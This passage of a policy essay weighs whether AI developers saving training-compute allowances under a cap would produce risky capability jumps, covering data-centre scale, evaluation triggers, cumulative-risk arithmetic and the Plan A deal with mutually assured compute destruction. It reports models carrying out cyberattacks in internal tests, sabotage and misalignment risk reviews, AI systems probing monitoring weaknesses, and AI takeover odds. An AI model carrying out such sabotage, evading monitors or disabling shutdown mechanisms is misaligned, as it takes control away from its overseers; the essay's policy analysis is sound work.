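This is greatest when t is 1/q. Epoch AI's central estimates are that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35 for the same money. These make q about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own figure.

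That calculation suits a developer that can do more computing if it has more time. A saver's allowance fixes its total computing, so a longer run only reduces the number of chips it needs. Starting 170 days earlier would mean using methods about 1.7 times less efficient, unless the saver could update them during the run. A saver with enough chips would therefore prefer a short run. A saver with too few could also add new chips partway through, which Epoch AI considers possible with some engineering effort.

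### The largest sites of 2026

The biggest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed per chip in the example, it could do 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days and finish the eightfold run in 156 days. Enough chips for a run that size already exist in one place, although SpaceXAI shares the site with other users.

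Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. It expects no site to be much bigger than Colossus 2 until late 2027, when one in Cedar Rapids should reach the capacity of 3.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough to do the eightfold run in about nine weeks. If 3.3-fold annual growth continued, the largest site would become 36 times as powerful in three years, while saving allowance for three years would permit a run only 8.08 times as large. Chips would be a tighter limit than allowance only if the cap, or something else, also discouraged companies from building.

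Epoch AI points out that a company might not use a whole data centre as a single training cluster. A company could also link several campuses for one run, but this is uncommon, and developers have demonstrated it only on runs below the frontier.

All of this assumes a cap that starts near today's frontier. Under the original limits in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, three years of saving would allow a run of only 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2029. About 15,000 chips, or 1% of Colossus 2, could do that in 100 days, so hardware would not be an obstacle.

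### Pooling chips on a national scale

A government could bring together more chips than any company has. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around two years ahead of the trend at the time. Their estimate assumes that the project combines private computing and spends about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak.

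The project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this feasible because developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power for 2027, and the government could give the project priority for equipment.

Their estimate of the run is probably too high, because they assume that chips sustain 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For an H100, that would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, more than twice the speed measured in the Megatron tests. At the measured speed, 27 million H100s would do about 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, still more than ten times as much as the eightfold run.

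Much of this increase comes from buying new chips. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Under a cap, a combined project would also need the companies' combined allowance, so a ban on transfers between them would restrain it even if the chips were available. A government running the project could presumably exempt it.

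Berg and Ho also warn that money cannot remove every delay. Developers test new methods on smaller runs before committing to a large one, and each test takes time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saying on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a long and expensive run. A developer that had saved most of its allowance would have done few of these tests at scale, so it would be risking three years of allowance on a run with little testing behind it.

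### Chips that work while the allowance waits

The chips that train a model can also run one for customers, and a training allowance would not count that work. A developer could therefore save its allowance for years without leaving millions of chips idle. It could use nearly all its chips to serve customers in those years, then move some of them to training when it was ready to spend the allowance.

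Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of that year, equal to 1.74 million H100s, could have done the eightfold run in 134 days, and half the fleet could have done it in about 270. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing to grow roughly fourfold again in 2026. If it did, 2.3 million H100-equivalents would be about a third of the fleet at the end of 2026.

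The switch would still be expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would use about $11 billion of chip time. OpenAI could afford this, since it planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. But unless it found replacement chips, its customers would get slower service or pay more for several months. Chip supply was tight in 2026, and rental prices rose by about 30%.

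Some chips would also be hard to reassign. Cloud companies serve some of the users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on machines that the developers may not control, and Epoch AI notes that the developers may be unable to switch those machines to research. Chips spread over many small sites are poorly suited to a single training run.

Renting could fill part of the gap. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer could also build a gigawatt-scale data centre, which takes about two years. If it started construction when it started saving, the new site could be ready for its large run in year 3. Until then, its existing chips would all be busy with customers, so an inspector looking for unused hardware would find no sign of the coming run. The clearest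 warning would be the developer's balance of saved allowance.

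## Whether one large step is more dangerous than several small ones

A developer that saved its allowance for three years could do a training run as large as the schedule would have allowed anyway about 18 months later. Whether that run does extra harm depends on what makes AI dangerous, and arguments about sudden jumps tend to mix three claims. Risk might depend on the highest level of capability any system has reached, on the size of the step from one system to the next, or on total exposure to dangerous systems over time.

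The usual contrast with carbon relies on the claim that danger depends on the level of capability a developer reaches. But a developer that jumps to a given level has the same capability as one that climbs there slowly. If the level were all that mattered, saving allowances would do harm only by letting a developer reach it sooner, and the jump would be no worse than a slightly looser cap. Anyone who thinks the jump is bad in itself must also show that one large step is more dangerous than several small ones.

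### Risk and the level of capability

Outside evaluators put a lot of weight on how capable a model is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's view that its July models carried little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The three reviewers, from METR, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

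This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve, and nobody knows at what size it will stop being valid. A training run eight times as large would reduce the safety margin, but so would the same increase spread over several years.

METR's second review gives some reason to distinguish the level of AI capability from the speed of progress. Anthropic thinks AI systems that improve AI may start to become a problem once they have doubled the pace of progress. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), the company said in August that its models had not reached that point, but was less confident in this judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the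 risk of catastrophe was low. Progress may therefore have sped up a good deal while the models remained too weak to be very dangerous.

Some developers' rules also depend on a model's capability level, whether it reached that level in a small step or a large one. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, after internal tests put the model over a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The pause was probably short, since GPT-6 Astra was leading Epoch AI's index by September.

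If risk does depend on the level reached, a regulator can correct for saving in advance. When allowances grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a developer's training run can be at most 2.71 times that year's allowance, however long the developer has saved. Dividing every allowance by 2.71 would therefore keep all developers from exceeding the intended path. However, developers that spent their allowance every year would run about two years behind that path, and the correction would fail if developers could buy one another's allowances.

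### Why the step might matter in itself

In its 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, Google DeepMind assumes that general capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing and research effort grow gradually. It calls this assumption approximate continuity. If this holds, safety researchers can concentrate on the dangers that the next few increases in scale might bring, and find out where their methods fail before the failures become catastrophic. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because the inputs could grow very quickly.

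A saver's run doesn't meet the condition in this assumption, because its compute rises by a factor of 8.08 at once. Capability could therefore jump even if DeepMind is right about how it responds to gradual growth. Other developers are less sure that capability always responds smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

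Small steps also make earlier safety work more useful. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Extending an assessment can be reasonable for a slightly better model trained in a similar way, but it would be much harder to defend for a model trained with eight times the compute after three years of new methods.

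Evaluators can also run out of tests hard enough to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem. METR thought the model was probably an ordinary advance on the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from testing alone without developing harder tasks.

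This happened with a step that METR considered roughly normal. After an unusually large step, evaluators might find that the new model solved all their tests, without learning how much more it could do. With several smaller steps, they could have built harder tests between models, provided they had the money and staff.

Suppose the harm from a step grows with the square of its size in orders of magnitude (OOMs), because larger steps bring more surprises and make each surprise harder to contain. An eightfold step is 0.903 OOMs, so its harm is 0.82. Covering the same distance at 0.2 OOMs a year takes about 4.5 yearly steps, each with a harm of 0.04, for a total of 0.18. The large step is then about 4.5 times as harmful as the small steps combined. If harm grew only in proportion to step size, the totals would be equal. The squared rule is an assumption, as it was in the smog example, and nobody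 has measured such a relationship for AI.

The danger of a jump in capability probably depends on both the size of the jump and how capable the resulting model is. OpenAI's early numbered models each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, a far larger step than saving would allow, and none of them caused a catastrophe. But those models were weak, so mistakes about them did little harm. The same mistakes could do far more harm with a model that can break into computer networks. A harmless jump in 2020 is therefore probably weak evidence that a jump from the present frontier would be safe.

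### Time to test during a large run

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a reason to care about the size of steps even if there is no discontinuity. Safety work takes time, and at each stage people need to do enough of it to make the next stage safe. He warns against imagining a single pause that produces a lot of safety research, after which the race resumes as before. He would rather have a system that keeps applying at every new level, with standards developers can realistically meet and a way to approve the next stage.

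A developer that saves its allowances has plenty of time before its training run but very little between one level of compute and the next. If the run lasts 100 days at a constant speed, it passes the compute of the developer's last model on day 12. It reaches twice that amount on day 25, four times on day 50 and eight times on day 99. If the developer instead trained at the limit every year, each doubling would take 18 months.

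Developers have written rules that would force them to look at a model partway through. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, set the figure at four times and applied it in the middle of training as well. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for six times. The last column shows how often the same triggers would apply to a developer on the 0.2 OOM schedule, counting only raw compute:

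| Increase that triggers new tests | Days on which the saver must test | Time between tests on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 25, 50 and 99 | 1.5 years |
| 4 times | 50 | 3 years |
| 6 times | 74 | 3.9 years |

Better methods would make the scheduled tests more frequent. At Tadepalli's rate of improvement, effective compute would rise almost fourfold a year, and Anthropic's trigger would be met about once a year.

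If the developer had to stop at each trigger until somebody approved the next stage, its large step would become two or more smaller ones. Training can resume from a stored copy of the model, so the main drawbacks would be delay and idle chips. However, tests of a half-trained model can give misleading results, as they did for the early version of Mythos Preview, because post-training comes at the end.

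These triggers were also voluntary and required tests, not an automatic halt. Anthropic has since revised its policy and, according to SiliconANGLE, publishes a risk report every three to six months. A 100-day run could begin and end between two reports, although Anthropic also reviews models before its own staff use them. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, criticised the company for giving up its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Because a developer can rewrite its own rules, they offer weak protection against a run that it has spent three years preparing.

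The AI Futures Project suggests a different delay, in which companies could use an AI model in their research only once a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This rule wouldn't shrink the saver's step, but it would keep the new model from helping to build its successor until people had nine months' experience with it. The group thinks the rule would work best when AI is speeding up research most, because an old model would then lag furthest behind the newest one.

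### Harm that builds up over time

Much of the harm AI already causes comes from models well behind the frontier. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. AI made familiar kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more persistent. Harm like this depends on how many people use capable systems and for how long, so a rule about the next frontier training run would do little to reduce it in the short term.

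Developers also learn how models misbehave by watching them work. In February 2026 Anthropic rated as "very low" the chance that its models would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation that had given them access. By August it had raised this to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, and that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The latest step in capability was not unusually large, since Anthropic's strongest unreleased model at that time was a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. A developer that trained nothing new for two years would have fewer such incidents but would also learn less about how stronger models misbehave.

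The most direct attempt to limit accumulated risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which suggests that a government could require each leading company to keep existential risk below a set amount per month, such as 1%. In the group's scenario, AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to beating top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group hopes the risk limit would reduce that chance to about 40%.

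Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%

which is close to the target. The calculation works only if the period still lasts 18 months. If the limit slowed progress so much that it took three years, there would be 108 company-months and the total risk would rise to 66%. Keeping it at 40% would then require a monthly limit of about 0.47%. A limit on monthly risk controls the total only when somebody also limits the number of months.

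The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% monthly risk is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the result would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the group expects companies to find it difficult to keep the risk down to 1%. For example, they might need plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected" and assurance that managers would follow them.

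The question in the opening example, whether a company should be able to save its training compute, also applies to this risk limit. If only the total mattered, a company that took no risk for eleven months could take 12% in the twelfth, with about the same overall chance of disaster as if it had spread the risk over the year. The AI Futures Project expects the later stages to be riskier than the early ones, and would set the monthly maximum above the average to allow for this. Letting companies save risk would be another way to allow for it. But assessors would have to estimate the risk of the dangerous month in advance, and they would have the least relevant experience when the company was attempting something far beyond its previous models.

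### Adding up three years of risk

As an illustration in arbitrary units, suppose each year's risk depends on the size of the training run behind the most capable model that exists that year, and the total risk is the sum over three years. On the smooth path, the run sizes for the three years are 1.585, 2.512 and 3.981. If everyone waits while one developer saves its allowances, they are 1, 1 and 8.08. If its rivals keep to the schedule, they are 1.585, 2.512 and 8.08.

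| How yearly risk rises with compute | Smooth path | One saver, everyone else waits | One saver, rivals keep to schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm (zero at size 1) | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| With the square root | 4.84 | 4.84 | 5.69 |
| In proportion | 8.08 | 10.08 | 12.17 |

If risk grows with the logarithm of compute, total risk over three years falls by about a quarter when everyone saves, because the lower risk in the first two years outweighs the higher risk in the third. Adding a fourth year narrows the gap, but the saver's total is still lower, at 1.81 against 2.0 for the smooth path. If risk is proportional to compute, saving raises the three-year total by a quarter. The saver's final run uses as much compute as the smooth path's three models combined, and using the old model of size 1 for the first two years adds further risk.

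If yearly risk grows with the square root of compute, so that doubling the compute raises it by 41%, the two paths are almost exactly equal in risk. Saving makes the world a little safer if risk grows more slowly than that, and more dangerous if it grows faster. Average capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so saving would be a little safer if risk followed average capability. But risk may rise faster. If it followed a model's time horizon, a run with eight times the compute would multiply it by about 3.7, and the scores would be about 5.5 for the smooth path and 5.7 for the saver. The estimates behind that factor are much too rough to tell whether saving makes AI safer or more dangerous.

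The last column matters more in practice because developers compete. There, a saver's two years of waiting don't lower the total, because rivals have trained the larger models anyway. Its run then adds to the total under all three rules. A developer that waits lowers the frontier only if everyone else waits too, whereas a carbon emitter that waits keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air in the meantime, whatever other emitters do. If every developer's models contributed separately to the risk, as the monthly limit assumes, one developer's waiting would reduce the risk even if its rivals didn't wait.

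None of these totals includes a penalty for the step itself or a benefit from safety research during the wait. Waiting also exposes the world to other dangers that safe and very capable AI might reduce. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year, and an average person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%. On those numbers, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy for the first few years, when there are simple problems to solve, but perhaps not for decades.

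### Plan A and the dry tinder problem

The closest real dispute over saved-up computing is about Plan A, a proposed US–China deal that would nearly halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson compared those chips to dry tinder. While the deal lasts, researchers can use the chips to help make AI safer. If it fails, the chips could make an intelligence explosion much faster than it would have been without any deal.

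Davidson takes the rate of growth from Plan A's own supplement. The stock of computing grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year until 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year from 2034 to 2040. That makes it roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 100 times larger again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which gives these results for an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

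| Year in which the deal fails | Computing compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

Software would add to the problem. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion would also grow through the 2030s.

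According to Forethought, this creates two dangers. The deal might be unstable, because a secret project could reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a week, and fear of such a project would tempt others to move first. And if an open race broke out, it would be faster and more dangerous than a race today.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds little risk. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent an explosion, the extra chips could raise the risk a lot by ending that shortage.

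Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the deal has an even chance of failing. If the risk of disaster is 75% without a deal and 10% if the deal lasts, the deal is worth making even if its failure makes disaster certain, because the average risk with the deal is 55%. If the risk is 10% without a deal and 2% if the deal lasts, the deal is worth making only if its failure carries a risk below 18%. An even chance of failure is plausible, since a member of the Plan A team has put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%.

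### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese attack, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same conditions. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the chips. The AI Futures Project says it proposed this because an international agreement could leave a large amount of computing power unused, and that domestic limits, which would not last as long, have less need of this arrangement.

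Davidson doubts that a country would detect a violation in time. If the explosion takes only days, other countries would have only days to stop it, and the cheating side could copy its models and methods elsewhere before it lost its data centres. It might also have millions of AI systems as capable as human experts looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Destroying the chips fast enough would be difficult, particularly if the cheater had disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the sites. One country might also have to rely on another to stop a third. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the Americans would have to trust China to destroy them.

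His greatest worry is that a government would not go through with it. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would also discourage a country from destroying its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own in return. China would have an extra reason to hesitate. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing and China has 20%, but each also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach. The United States has 80% of these stored chips and China has 8%, so if each destroyed the other's data centres, China would be left with a tenth of the United States' computing instead of more than half.

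The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would attack automatically if they detected a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

A country may not want to break the deal. In an example from Carlsmith, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It has good reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise its own risk from 10% to 50%, so it may prefer to keep the deal. This reason to keep the deal lasts only while both governments believe the danger is real, and Davidson expects presidents and public opinion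 to change while the deal is in force.

He proposes the opposite approach of stopping the construction of chips and factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, there would be much less hardware available for a sudden jump. But software may be the more dangerous way to make progress. With plenty of chips, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text, whereas a more efficient system might reason in internal numbers that nobody can follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

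Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. He favours starting with software because a government that changed its mind could build more chips later, while one that started with hardware would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories. He is still sympathetic to Plan A as a whole and accepts that its safety benefits might outweigh the problem he describes.

### Speed against what people learn first

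The main reply is that speed may not be the biggest source of danger. The danger could depend a lot on how well people understand AI when an explosion begins, and that understanding should improve over the years the deal lasts. An explosion also need not run as fast as possible, because the people and AI systems involved would have some influence over its pace.

The two sides would have to disagree about how much a year of safety work during the explosion is worth compared with a year beforehand. For a rough calculation, suppose the deal begins in 2030 and fails in 2033, so that researchers have three more years to prepare but the explosion takes two weeks instead of a year. If a year of work is worth the same in both periods, the deal is clearly better, with about three years of useful work against one. It is worse only if a year during the explosion is worth more than about 3.1 ordinary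 years. If the deal fails in 2040, after ten years of preparation, that threshold is about ten.

The AI Futures Project itself argues that time late in an intelligence explosion is especially valuable, because much smarter AI systems can help with the work. Taken alone, that supports Davidson's view. But Plan A expects AI to approach the level of top human experts while the deal is in force, and would give researchers huge amounts of computing power, so its years of preparation would be much more productive than ordinary years of research. Nobody has good estimates of how valuable either period would be.

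For a saved training allowance, the question is again whether people learn enough during two years of waiting to make up for a larger step. The case for waiting is weaker here than under Plan A, which would put those years and a great deal of computing into safety research. A company that saves its allowance might do the same, but it might also spend the time serving customers and planning its next model. Its rivals would probably go on training too, so the world would gain little time.

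Plan A adds chips that would not exist without it, whereas a saved allowance only lets a developer put more of the existing chips into one run. That makes the danger from saved allowances easier to remove. A regulator could cancel them without destroying a data centre, much as EPA planned to cancel saved smog permits, though developers that had given up two years of training to save them would fight the decision.
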